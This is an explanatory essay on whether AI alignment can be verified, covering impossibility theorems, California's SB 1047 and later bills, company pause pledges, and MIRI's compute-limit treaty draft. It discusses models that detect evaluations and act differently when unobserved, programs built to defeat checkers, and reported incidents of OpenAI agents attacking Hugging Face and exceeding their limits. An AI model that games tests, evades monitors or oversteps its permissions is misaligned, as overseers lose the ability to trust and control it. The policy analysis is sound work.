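*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the halting problem to show that no checker can correctly judge every program's safety. Suppose you want to know whether a program finishes. You could put it inside a larger program that runs it where it can't affect anything and then, if it finishes, wipes a hospital's records. The larger program does harm if and only if the inner one finishes, so a checker that correctly judged every program's safety could be used to find out whether any program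 finishes. That is the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can solve.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to practically any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. It applies whenever some programs have the property and others lack it. "Never harms anyone" and "never prints the letter X" are both such properties.

The preprint *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and does something forbidden if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians know of no such number below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, but they have not proved that none exists. An inspector could therefore understand every line of the program and still be unable to certify it as safe.

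The difficulty therefore affects all software and does not come from the opacity of neural networks. Regulators still certify the programs that help fly aircraft. They can do so because they don't need a method that works for every conceivable program.

### From every program to one neural network

Melo, Máximo and colleagues applied Rice's theorem to alignment in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), a preprint later published in *Scientific Reports* as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They assume the existence of a "judge", a program that looks at an AI's input and output and decides whether the output is acceptable. Nobody has such a program for human values. They show that even with one, no verifier can decide for an arbitrary AI whether all of its outputs would pass. They stress that the result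 concerns arbitrary AIs, and they acknowledge that they are restating established theorems.

An ordinary neural network is not arbitrary in this sense, because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations for each output and so always finishes. If its input is $L$ bits long, a verifier could try all $2^L$ possible inputs and run the judge on each output. Melo and colleagues call alignment in this case "decidable, though intractable". For a prompt of 125 characters, $L$ is 1,000, which allows about 10<sup>301</sup> inputs. Checking them all is logically possible, but no computer will ever finish.

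An AI agent runs a network in a loop, acting, seeing the result and acting again. This loop may never end, so Melo and colleagues would add a counter that stops the agent after a set number of steps. They point out that the counter would not make the agent aligned. It would only make it possible, in principle, for a computer to determine whether the agent is aligned.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), another preprint, objects that limiting AI to programs that always finish still leaves a verification problem. It accepts that exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed system is safe on one finite machine. But no algorithm can certify a safety property for all possible finite machines at once, which follows from a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. This objection matters little in practice, because a regulator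 who licenses one model for known data centres doesn't need a certificate that covers every possible computer.

Time is a more serious obstacle. If a program may run for at most $T$ steps, a checker can find out whether it misbehaves by running it for $T$ steps. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. A program could run the checker on itself and, if the checker finished early enough, use the remaining time to do the opposite of what it predicted. In a simulation with eight checkers and eight time limits, only the checker that used all the allowed time was right about the program written to defeat it, and the others were wrong every time. A checker that is always right also needs more memory than the programs it judges, so a regulator who wanted certainty about a huge AI system would need a computer with more memory than the system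 uses.

### What "coNP-complete" means

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), a preprint, makes the boldest claims, presenting five "pillars of impossibility". The one most relevant to verification is that checking whether an AI is safe is coNP-complete.

A yes-or-no question is in the class coNP if every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Is this system safe on every input?" can be such a question, since one harmful input proves that the answer is no. A coNP-complete problem is among the hardest in the class, because a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the others. Most computer scientists believe no fast method exists, though nobody has proved it.

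Yao's proof uses tautologies, which are logical formulas that are true whether their variables are true or false, such as "A or not A". A formula with $m$ variables has $2^m$ combinations of true and false, and on the hardest formulas, the time every known method takes to check for a tautology grows exponentially with $m$. Yao constructs an AI that takes one combination as its input, behaves safely if the formula is true for that combination, and does harm if it is false. The AI is safe on every input exactly when the formula is a tautology, so a fast way to check the safety of any AI would also be a fast way to check whether any formula is a tautology.

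This is a statement about the worst case. Many formulas are easy to check, and Yao notes that engineers have formally verified hardware and software for decades. Similarly, chess has around 10<sup>44</sup> positions, too many to check one by one, yet chess programs judge most positions well enough to beat any human.

Yao's abstract extends the result to "non-zero error tolerances", but the theorem covers only tolerances below the smallest error rate an imperfect system can have. If the input has $m$ bits and all inputs are equally likely, that rate is $2^{-m}$, which corresponds to a single bad input. The theorem therefore concerns a regulator who would refuse a system over one bad input, though the abstract's wording seems to cover one who accepts some risk.

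Yao argues that high-stakes uses require an error rate as low as one in a billion, and that verifying such a rate is intractable for any sufficiently complex system. But the theorem only covers tolerances up to a threshold of $2^{-m}$, which falls as the input length $m$ grows and is about one in a billion when $m$ is 30. For longer inputs, the theorem does not cover a tolerance of one in a billion. A regulator could in principle check that tolerance with about three billion error-free runs on randomly chosen inputs. That would be very expensive, but the number of runs does not grow with input length.

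Yao has a better argument for caring about worst cases. Random samples are reassuring only if harmful inputs turn up at random, but a capable system with bad aims would look for them, as would a human attacker. This is a good reason not to rely on average failure rates, but it is based on how such systems and attackers behave, and the theorem does not strengthen it.

The other pillars need stronger assumptions. One calculation shows that safe systems are a tiny fraction of all possible systems if exactly one behaviour counts as safe, but users of a real system would accept many behaviours. Another pillar is that safe systems have "measure zero", meaning that a random choice of weights would practically never produce one. But in Yao's own simulation, 0.37 per cent of 50,000 randomly chosen simple systems had a hazard rate below 1 per cent. Developers also do not choose weights at random. Yao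 writes that the results are not "a declaration of impossibility", which is hard to reconcile with the names of the five pillars. The preprint ends with three options: limit AI's capabilities, accept some risk, or find new methods that make systems safe by construction.

### Systems that change themselves

A certificate that a system is safe may no longer hold after the system modifies itself. The second half of *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* examines this problem. The proof assumes that a system can run any computation, and that its way of modifying itself turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one. Under these and some technical conditions, no algorithm can always determine in advance whether a system will keep its safety status after its next modification. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, this time to that property.

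According to the preprint, a second AI supervising the first would have blind spots unless it were just as general, because only then could it understand everything the first might do. But a supervisor that general would need its own supervisor, and so on without end.

The preprint also describes two ways around the result. If the system can change itself only in a fixed, limited set of ways, the theorem may no longer apply, but the system loses some capacity to improve. If the system stops after each change until someone rechecks it, it never acts unchecked, but the rechecks take time and may be imperfect. A regulator could require either. According to the preprint, its results do not imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

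A regulator may also accept a small total risk. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) models a gate that accepts or rejects each change a system proposes to make to itself. At step $n$, the gate lets a dangerous change through with probability $\delta_n$. The preprint requires the sum of all the $\delta_n$ to be finite while the gate keeps approving useful changes indefinitely.

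For example, suppose the gate always misses 1 per cent of dangerous changes. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it lets through at least one of 100 dangerous changes is 63 per cent. If it instead misses 1 in 100 at the first step, 1 in 400 at the second, 1 in 900 at the third and so on, the total risk never reaches 1.7 per cent. The gate therefore has to become stricter very quickly while still letting some improvements through. The preprint proves that this is impossible for some kinds of gates and changes and achievable for others.

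### When two models pass the same tests

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a preprint, presents a theorem about evaluation awareness. It assumes that an evaluator sees a model's behaviour only in a limited set of situations, that models can respond to signs that they are being tested, and that there are two different models that behave identically in all the tested situations but differently elsewhere. It follows that no test limited to those situations can tell the two models apart.

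The conclusion follows mostly from the third assumption. The theorem is still useful because that assumption is realistic. Santos-Grueiro trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation, and it complied less reliably when the prompt only hinted at one. This shows that such models can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. Santos-Grueiro says the theorem "is not intended as a universal impossibility result".

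The preprint also proves a limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and use. If $I$ is the amount of information the model receives about whether it is in a test, the difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most $\sqrt{2I}$. When the model receives no such information, $I$ is zero and its behaviour can't differ. But the bound rises steeply from there. With natural logarithms, $I$ is about 0.69 when the model can always tell, and a value of only 0.02 already allows a difference of up to 0.2, or 20 percentage points.

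The theorem covers only evidence from a model's behaviour, so it doesn't show that every kind of evidence must fail. For a regulator, this is an argument for more realistic tests and for access to the model's internals.

### Refusing when in doubt

All these results are much less threatening if a checker may refuse to approve a system. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* proves that no fast checker can both approve every safe system and never approve an unsafe one. Regulators routinely give up on approving everything that is safe. A medicines agency, for example, turns down drugs that might be safe when their makers haven't shown that they are.

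The eBPF verifier, which protects the core of an operating system, admits only extension programs that it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. In another scheme, each program must come with a proof of its safety that the receiving computer can check. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can meet all its obligations if it has a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse.

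A cautious rule can reject safe machines along with unsafe ones, and Pérez-Acle measured how often this happened with very simple machines. A crude rule that never admitted an unsafe machine admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe ones when the machines had three internal states, but only 47.3 per cent when they had five. For advanced AI, a rule that admits only provably safe systems might admit none, but this would be due to a lack of evidence rather than a theorem.

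Pérez-Acle also tested how often the hard cases arise by chance. Of 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and a test that ran each program for 128 steps caught every one known to be unsafe. But programs written to defeat a checker succeeded against every checker that stopped early. Critics of the halt argument can fairly say that the theorems depend on contrived programs, and its supporters can fairly reply that a superintelligence that understood its examiners might behave like one. Which side is right depends on what training produces, and a theorem about all programs can't settle that.

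Pérez-Acle argues that evidence can confirm that a program has done something, such as obtain a signed approval before changing any data, but such evidence can't confirm for every program that it will never do something. "The system must never cause harm" is therefore a poor condition for a one-off certificate. A halt is also a "never" rule, and nobody proposes to certify in advance that a company will always obey it. Inspectors would have to keep checking, as they would under a licence that lets development continue.

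### Building from proven parts

Melo and colleagues conclude from Rice's theorem that if developers can't check an arbitrary AI after building it, they should build it to have the required property from the start. Developers would begin with a few components that provably have the property and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, however large it becomes. Melo and colleagues think this supports Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's view that provably safe systems are the only viable path to controllable general AI.

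For some properties, the method already works on large neural networks. Each layer of a network finishes its calculation, so a network of a hundred layers finishes too. A developer who wants an output between 0 and 1 can add a final step that forces it into that range, whatever the weights are.

Alignment is different because a single layer, which multiplies and adds numbers, is neither aligned nor misaligned. What the whole network does depends on billions of trained weights acting together. Developers therefore have no aligned components to start from and no rule for combining layers that would preserve alignment, and Melo and colleagues' proposal supplies neither.

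Melo and colleagues offer a shortcut, which is to run the judge on every output and replace any output it rejects with a harmless one. This works for a network of any size, as long as the network always finishes running. But it guarantees only that every final output passes the judge, and they concede that defining the judge is the main difficulty. A judge can easily confirm that a number lies between 0 and 1, but to confirm that 10,000 lines of code contain no sabotage, it would have to understand the code about as well as the AI that wrote it. An agent can also do harm through a series of steps that each look innocent, and a judge that checks one output at a time would pass them all.

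Provably safe construction is therefore a reasonable way to guarantee narrow properties, such as stopping after a fixed number of steps or never using a forbidden command. As of 2026, no one knows how to use it to build a large neural network with proven alignment, though Rice's theorem does not rule this out.

### What Yampolskiy concludes

Tamlyn Hunt relies on the work of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who introduced the idea of "unverifiability" in 2017. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* credits him with identifying the "verifier regress", the problem that whoever checks a system must also be checked. Yampolskiy argues that governments should consider moratoriums and partial bans, and that work on AI safety should continue. Hunt's essay, by contrast, claims in its title that safety research "only enables" the dangers.

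Yampolskiy's two recommendations are consistent only if partial assurance has some value, because safety research would be pointless if anything short of a guarantee were useless. If it does have value, the policy question is how much assurance is enough, which the theorems don't determine. Few supporters of a halt need the theorems to settle that question, and MIRI denies that it demands proof at all.

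An adviser who hears that a theorem makes AI unverifiable can ask whether it still holds for one particular system, with a stated tolerance for failure and a regulator who can refuse approval. None of the results described here shows that verification is impossible under those conditions. That doesn't mean verification is feasible, since a task can be possible in principle and still be beyond everyone who attempts it. Step 1 of the argument for a halt has good support as a claim about present knowledge, but not as a claim about what is possible in principle.

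## Whether rules short of a halt can work without proof of safety

If nobody can yet verify that a very capable system is aligned, an inspector enforcing a law that admits only aligned systems has no way to decide which ones to admit. This part of step 2 is hard to dispute. But legislators can write other kinds of law, and testing the step requires asking what an inspector or a court would have to establish before acting on each kind.

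### What someone has to find out under each rule

Under a ban on unsafe models, an inspector has to find out what a model would do once people use it. This is easier for a weak model, because an inspector who shows that it can't cause a disaster, such as a major cyberattack, doesn't need to judge whether it would. Once a model is able to do the harm, the inspector must judge its aims or the safeguards around it, and safeguards are harder to judge if the model is capable enough to look for gaps in them.

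Approval works like a medicines licence, in that the developer applies and a regulator decides. If the standard is that the model must be aligned, the regulator still has to verify alignment, but if it is protected weights, a working shutdown procedure and a pass in certain named tests, an inspector can check each item. When approval is required before training, there is no model to examine, so the regulator has to judge a forecast of what the model will be able to do and the developer's plans for containing it. When approval is required before release, the regulator can test the model itself, but by then the developer has trained it and may have used it internally for months.

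If the standard does require alignment and nobody can tell whether a certain model meets it, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the developer must show that the model is aligned, it can't, and the regulator refuses approval. Such a law acts as a halt for every model strong enough to need the proof. If the state must show that the model is dangerously misaligned, it may well fail too, and the model goes on sale. Both laws can be enforced, but the first is much stricter than it looks and the second much weaker.

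Disclosure and audit rules can be applied without proof that a model is safe. A developer has to publish its safety plan, test results or accident reports, and an auditor compares what the company wrote with what it did. This can be difficult because companies can hide things, but the auditor does not need to know what goes on inside the model.

Liability requires even less knowledge of the model's aims, because it applies after the harm has happened. The claimant has to show that there was damage, that the model caused it, and usually that the developer was careless. A company could argue that its software acted on its own, but an analysis by the California State Senate describes a bill that would bar this defense for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. The prospect of ruinous damages gives a company good reason to be careful, but liability is useless in the case that step 3 describes,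 because after human extinction no one would be left to bring a claim.

Members of the House of Lords have proposed amending a British cyber security bill to let a minister order the shutdown of an AI system or data centre as a last resort, if a problem with it poses a catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure, national security or human life (Mondaq, 2026). The minister would have to recognise an emergency in time, but would not have to verify that any system was aligned. The government rejected the idea, and the Cabinet Office told the BBC that blocking access in Britain would not stop anyone from developing or misusing such systems elsewhere. That objection applies equally to a halt in one country.

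| Rule | What someone must establish | Does this require verifying alignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on unsafe models | What the model would do in use | Yes, once the model is capable of serious harm and safeguards can't be relied on |
| Approval before training | That the forecast and the plans meet the standard | Only if the standard includes alignment |
| Approval before release | That the finished model meets the standard | Only if the standard includes alignment |
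| Disclosure and audit | That the company published its plans and followed them | No |
| Liability after harm | Damage, its cause and usually carelessness | No |
| Emergency shutdown | That a grave danger exists now | No |

### Saying what "unsafe" means

Any rule that uses the word "safe" needs to define it, and David Manheim argues in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* that AI developers have not done so. He compares this with how an engineer rates a metal rod for a certain load, temperature range and length of time, then tests it against those limits. The same rod may pass for one use and fail for another. Language models have no comparable specification of what they must and must not do, or of where people may use them. Testers who attack a model to find its faults can check for known failures, but they have no standard to judge the model against. Manheim concludes that a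 model is unsafe if its developer releases it without a standard, a successful test against that standard and clear limits on use.

Commenters on Manheim's post objected that a rod is just as strong without a written standard, and that people can sensibly discuss when a grizzly bear is safe without one. One thought that outside testers' failure to make GPT-4 do dangerous things was real evidence that this was hard to do. Manheim conceded that a system can be safe without anyone knowing it. He reworded his title to be about claims of safety, arguing that nobody can claim a system is safe in some respect unless they can say what would make it unsafe in that respect.

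His argument is right in that form, and it counts against any bill that requires "safe AI" and leaves a regulator to define the term later. But it isn't an argument for a halt, because the legislature can write a definition itself. The harder problem is testing whether a model meets the definition. Nobody knows how to do that even for a standard as clear as "This model will never help anyone to kill a thousand people."

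### California's attempt to require assurance

California's legislators faced this problem in 2024. On 7 February, Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and others of similar ability. It also included the kind of definition Manheim asks for, under which a model had a "hazardous capability" if it made certain disasters significantly easier to cause. These included chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that caused mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage, and damage on the same scale by a model acting autonomously in ways that would be crimes if a human did them.

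Before training such a model, a developer had to determine whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, even after later modifications. A developer could do this if the new model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model that clearly had no such capability or one that had already qualified. The developer then had to certify the basis for its conclusion under penalty of perjury.

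A developer that couldn't make the determination could still train its model if it took on further duties. It had to protect the weights from theft, be able to shut the model down, write and follow a safety protocol, and hold off if an "unreasonable risk" of disaster remained. Making the determination exempted a developer from these duties. The determination concerned the model's capabilities rather than how it would behave, which is the shortcut available for weak models.

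The problem was the safety protocol, which had to provide "reasonable assurance" either that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that the safeguards would be sufficient to prevent critical harm. For a model that could autonomously do $500 million of damage, assurance about the safeguards is close to assurance about alignment. A developer with no reliable way of checking either could not honestly give it. Rob Sherman, a vice president at Meta, similarly complained in a letter to lawmakers that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist" (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2024).

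California lawmakers relaxed the bill's demand for proof of safety in stages. The April text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) allowed developers to consider whether they could make a positive safety determination, but no longer required them to. Later committee amendments, listed in a California State Assembly analysis, removed the "limited duty exemption", which had replaced that determination, and added third-party audits. In August, Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the change was made because models can behave in unexpected ways and developers could not foresee every harm.

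That explanation comes close to conceding that the critics were right about assurance. But the text had other influences too. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* relays a report that many of the August changes followed suggestions from Anthropic, and Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) found that possible misreadings of the bill influenced its final amendment.

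Under the new wording, a court would judge a developer's conduct rather than the result. Under the assurance standard, a developer that did everything right but could not vouch for its model would have broken the rule. The care standard requires the care that a reasonable person would have taken in a similar situation, which existing law already demands of everyone, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*. Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a court would consider how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer followed it, how rigorously it investigated the risks, and how its protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. A court can assess all of this without knowing whether the model is aligned. But if everyone in the industry is careless,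 the comparison with competitors may make ordinary carelessness look reasonable.

One clause in the final text still resembled a ban on unsafe models. It forbade a developer to release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. In practice, the developer would have judged the risk first, and the state's Attorney General would have had to persuade a court that the developer was wrong. The Attorney General could have argued that releasing a powerful model without knowing its aims is unreasonable in itself. A judge might have agreed, but probably not if every other company was also releasing such models.

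The penalties were modest as well. After the August amendments, a developer that broke the safety rules owed a civil penalty only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, so one that skipped its tests and was lucky would have paid nothing. The penalty for a first violation was at most 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that is $10 million, while the smallest financial loss that counted as a critical harm was $500 million. (A court could have added damages, and could have ordered a company to stop.)

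The bill would also have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether they complied with it, not whether their models were safe. A senior officer would have had to send the Attorney General a statement assessing, among other things, the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent a disaster. This was a sensible requirement, because a company can follow a bad protocol perfectly.

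Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, which could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings or with sensitive data. These reasons differed from those of critics who thought assurance was impossible, and he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The veto is therefore evidence of one governor's view of how to choose which models to regulate, not proof that safety rules for AI can't work. The August amendments are better evidence that a demand for assurance is hard to sustain.

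### The laws that followed

Laws on disclosure and audit followed in California and Illinois. California's *SB 53* sets a civil penalty for companies that do not comply, which the Attorney General enforces. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill shows that lawmakers narrowed it further. The safety protocols of SB 1047 became "frontier AI frameworks", which only large developers need, while developers that make less than $500 million face a less stringent transparency report. Some categories of incident count only if someone is harmed. A false statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The maximum penalty also fell from $10 million.

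The Senate-approved text of California's SB 813, the Voluntary AI Standards Act, would add certification. According to *CA Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, independent panels of experts, academics and officials would devise safety standards, then certify and monitor developers. A certificate means only as much as the standard behind it, so a panel that wanted to certify alignment would face the same difficulty as the drafters of SB 1047.

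Over these bills, lawmakers removed the requirements that someone vouch for a model and kept those that an auditor can check. This confirms step 2 for one kind of rule, since a duty to give assurance did not survive even in a bill whose backers wanted it. It also shows that enforceable rules exist, though it is too early to tell from their record whether they prevent a disaster.

### What companies promised and what they did

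Some developers had committed to stricter conditions than any of these laws impose. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in a version that took effect on 24 February 2026, under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor described the purpose in its headline as "to avoid slowing development".

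The reason for that condition is that if a careful company stops while its competitors carry on, less careful ones take the lead, and the world may be no safer. This would be a problem even if anyone could easily tell whether a company's safeguards were adequate. Supporters of a halt can fairly cite the episode as a reason not to rely on voluntary promises, but it doesn't favour a halt over a licensing requirement, because either would bind the competitors too.

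OpenAI has stopped some of its work more than once. After its agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, it announced on 18 August a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, for models it was preparing to release. The company adds in *Path to Astra* that it delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In September, after further incidents in which agents went beyond their limits, it said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

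OpenAI could begin these pauses without verifying that its models were aligned, because a company can establish from its records that its agents went where they were not allowed to go. A law could use the same trigger and require a developer to stop when an agent breaks out of its test environment or attacks an outside system. Deciding when to restart is harder, because the developer needs grounds to think the problem won't recur. OpenAI made that judgement itself, but a legislator turning its practice into a rule would have to decide who else must agree before training resumes, and on what evidence.

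On 28 September, the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before frontier training. Because the model wouldn't exist yet, the case would have to rest on the abilities the developer expects, the containment it has built and the monitoring it plans, rather than on the model's behaviour. The developer might try to show, for instance, that even a misaligned model couldn't do serious damage during training. That claim is narrower than alignment and perhaps easier to support for now, but it becomes harder to support as models become more capable.

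California's legislators had moved the other way. According to Calvin, the August 2024 amendments required developers to record specific tests before deployment instead of before training, because testing involves trial and error and developers may not be able to specify every test in advance. That is still difficult, but the Hugging Face attack began in an evaluation, before any release, so OpenAI's proposal gets the timing right. How much the proposal would achieve depends on who judges the safety case and whether they can reject it, since a company that writes and approves its own case is in much the same position as before.

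Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from the same month, sets out three steps: embedding evaluators from outside organisations in the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for the others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Even without being able to verify alignment, evaluators inside a company could follow a training run as it happens and learn of incidents that the company would prefer to keep quiet. But they can only report what they see unless a law or a contract lets them stop a run.

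Companies can agree to limit the pace of AI development without judging whether any model is aligned, either, as long as each can see that the others are keeping to the limits. Such an agreement gives researchers more time to work on alignment, and its value depends on how much they achieve in that time.

### Following the rules and still losing control

Supporters of a halt reasonably reply that a company can publish its framework, follow it, pass its audit and report an escape within the legal deadline, and the system will still have escaped. Inspectors can enforce these procedural duties because the duties concern the company's conduct, so a clean audit is direct evidence about the company and only indirect evidence about the model. The usual mistake in this part of the debate is to treat a company's compliance as proof that its model is safe, and a regulator under pressure to approve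 a popular product has a strong incentive to make it.

Barnett and Scher (2025) argue against light regulation in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. (Peter Barnett works on MIRI's Technical Governance Team and is not the Barnett who co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.) They compare four courses the world could take. One, which they call "extremely unsafe", is a "Light-Touch" future similar to the present, in which private companies stay in charge and governments intervene little. They rate its risks of losing control of AI and of misuse as high, and its risks of war and of lasting bad government as medium. For an international halt, they rate the risk of lasting bad government as medium and the other three as low.

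They list audits among the measures that might reduce racing between companies, but they leave open how a government could make sure that developers test their models well. A developer could put little effort into testing for dangerous abilities, give outside testers a weaker version of its model, skip a relevant test or leave out an important result. Even a test done honestly is of little use if the company then deploys a different model. Stricter rules and better inspection could deal with several of these compliance problems, for example by giving inspectors access to the full model and making companies keep records that show which version they deployed.

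Barnett and Scher's main objection would still apply if inspection improved. They consider how a light-touch world might reach a safe outcome. The United States might gain a decisive lead and impose control, defensive technology might keep ahead of new weapons, or the great powers might agree to monitor each other's AI projects while continuing to build. They argue that all these outcomes require alignment to be relatively easy, because AI development continues in each. They write that an agreement that forbids misaligned AI but broadly allows progress is "currently impossible" because current methods cannot reliably distinguish aligned AI from misaligned AI.

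That is step 2 again, and it is convincing for an agreement of that kind, but it doesn't cover an agreement that limits something countable, such as the scale of training. The ratings are also the judgement of two researchers who favour a halt, and the four courses they compare do not include a country that licenses AI strictly and refuses most applications.

Barnett and Scher mainly ask for a rule short of a halt. They think an immediate stop has too little political support, and they ask governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor dangerous AI projects and shut them down if governments decide to. They write that building it does not entail shutting anything down immediately, and that people can support it without accepting a particular estimate of the risk. So even at MIRI, some people who think only a halt will ultimately be enough see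 value in lesser measures now, as long as these make a later halt easier.

### How far regulators can go without certainty

Critics of the halt argument answer that regulators almost never have certainty and save lives anyway. Their best example is aviation. Under guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, a failure that would destroy an airliner should be "extremely improbable", meaning about one chance in a billion per hour of flight. Engineers calculate this figure because testing an aircraft for a billion hours would take more than 100,000 years. If each of two independent systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

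The example shows that a regulator can accept a very demanding safety claim without a complete test. This is possible because engineers have seen enough parts fail to know how often they do, and have grounds for treating the failures as independent. The parts also don't behave differently when an inspector is present. Regulators can't take any of this for granted with a very capable AI system. For example, if one copy of a model supervises another, the two may share the same fault, and multiplying their failure rates would then understate the chance that both fail.

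Still, critics of a halt need only show that rules can reduce the risk without proof that AI is safe, which is plausible even if AI is less predictable than an aircraft. Protecting weights from theft keeps dangerous models away from criminals, incident reports let companies learn from one another's accidents, and liability makes carelessness expensive. A legislator who rejects all these measures because they fall short of proof gives up their benefits, and gets nothing in return if the halt never passes.

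The remaining dispute is over how much risk the rules would leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI development carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year and that a good set of rules halves it. Over 20 years, the total chance falls from about 18 per cent to a little under 10 per cent. That is a large improvement over having no rules. Scher and colleagues, who consider a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, would still want a halt, but they could support the rules as well without contradicting themselves.

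The calculation also assumes that the risk is spread evenly over the years and that the rules work equally well throughout. MIRI's researchers expect most of the danger to come when systems far surpass people. Rules that halve accidents before then might do almost nothing about that danger, because a report within 72 hours or a lawsuit may come too late. If capabilities grow gradually and early failures are survivable, the same rules give regulators time to learn and tighten them. Whether the rules work therefore depends more on how AI develops than on how they are designed.

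Step 2 is therefore correct about laws that make permission depend on alignment, but wrong if applied to regulation in general. An adviser can test a bill by considering how its procedure would treat a model that is capable of great harm and whose alignment nobody can establish either way. If the procedure would block the model, the bill contains a halt for such models, and its sponsors should defend it as one. If the procedure would allow the model to be sold, the sponsors need to explain what would limit the damage if it turned out to be misaligned.

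## How a halt would be checked and enforced

Sponsors who defend a bill as a halt have to show that inspectors could check compliance. Step 4 of the argument is that inspectors could do this without judging whether any system is aligned. The most detailed plan for this is a draft international agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. They call its numbers guesses and say that the political will for it does not yet exist, but it is still the best text for testing step 4 because it spells out who would inspect what, and when.

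### Limits on training and on chips

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. The main rule limits the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Developers need approval for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. They must show inspectors their code and data and use only methods from an approved list, and the American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing. Smaller runs need no permission. Further training of models that predate the agreement has a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, because many of these models are public and no government can recall them.

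The ban starts at a low level of computation. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by what the resulting system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that in advance, so they limit computation and leave a margin for error.

To stop anyone from secretly breaking these limits, the draft also restricts chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. The owners keep their chips and can still use them for permitted work.

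The 16-chip limit fits the training limits. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format that the draft uses as its yardstick, or about 10<sup>15</sup>. If 16 of them are in use half the time, they perform about 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At that rate, they need about two weeks to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone with unmonitored chips could therefore cross the lower threshold fairly easily but would need a lot of patience to cross the upper one. (Scher and colleagues give about one week and two years, because they assume a less precise number format in which the chips work twice as fast.)

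### Why chips are easier to inspect than aims

An inspector can calculate the most training a site could have done by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the hours they ran, whatever software the owner used. If the inspector misses 100 chips, the violator gains at most the computation those chips can do. There is no such limit on the damage that could follow from missing a bad aim in a very capable model. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, a problem that doesn't arise when inspecting chips.

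If inspectors can't tell what a site is doing, the draft also lets them have its chips switched off and keep checking that they stay off. This removes any doubt about whether the chips are being used for training, but the owner loses the use of them.

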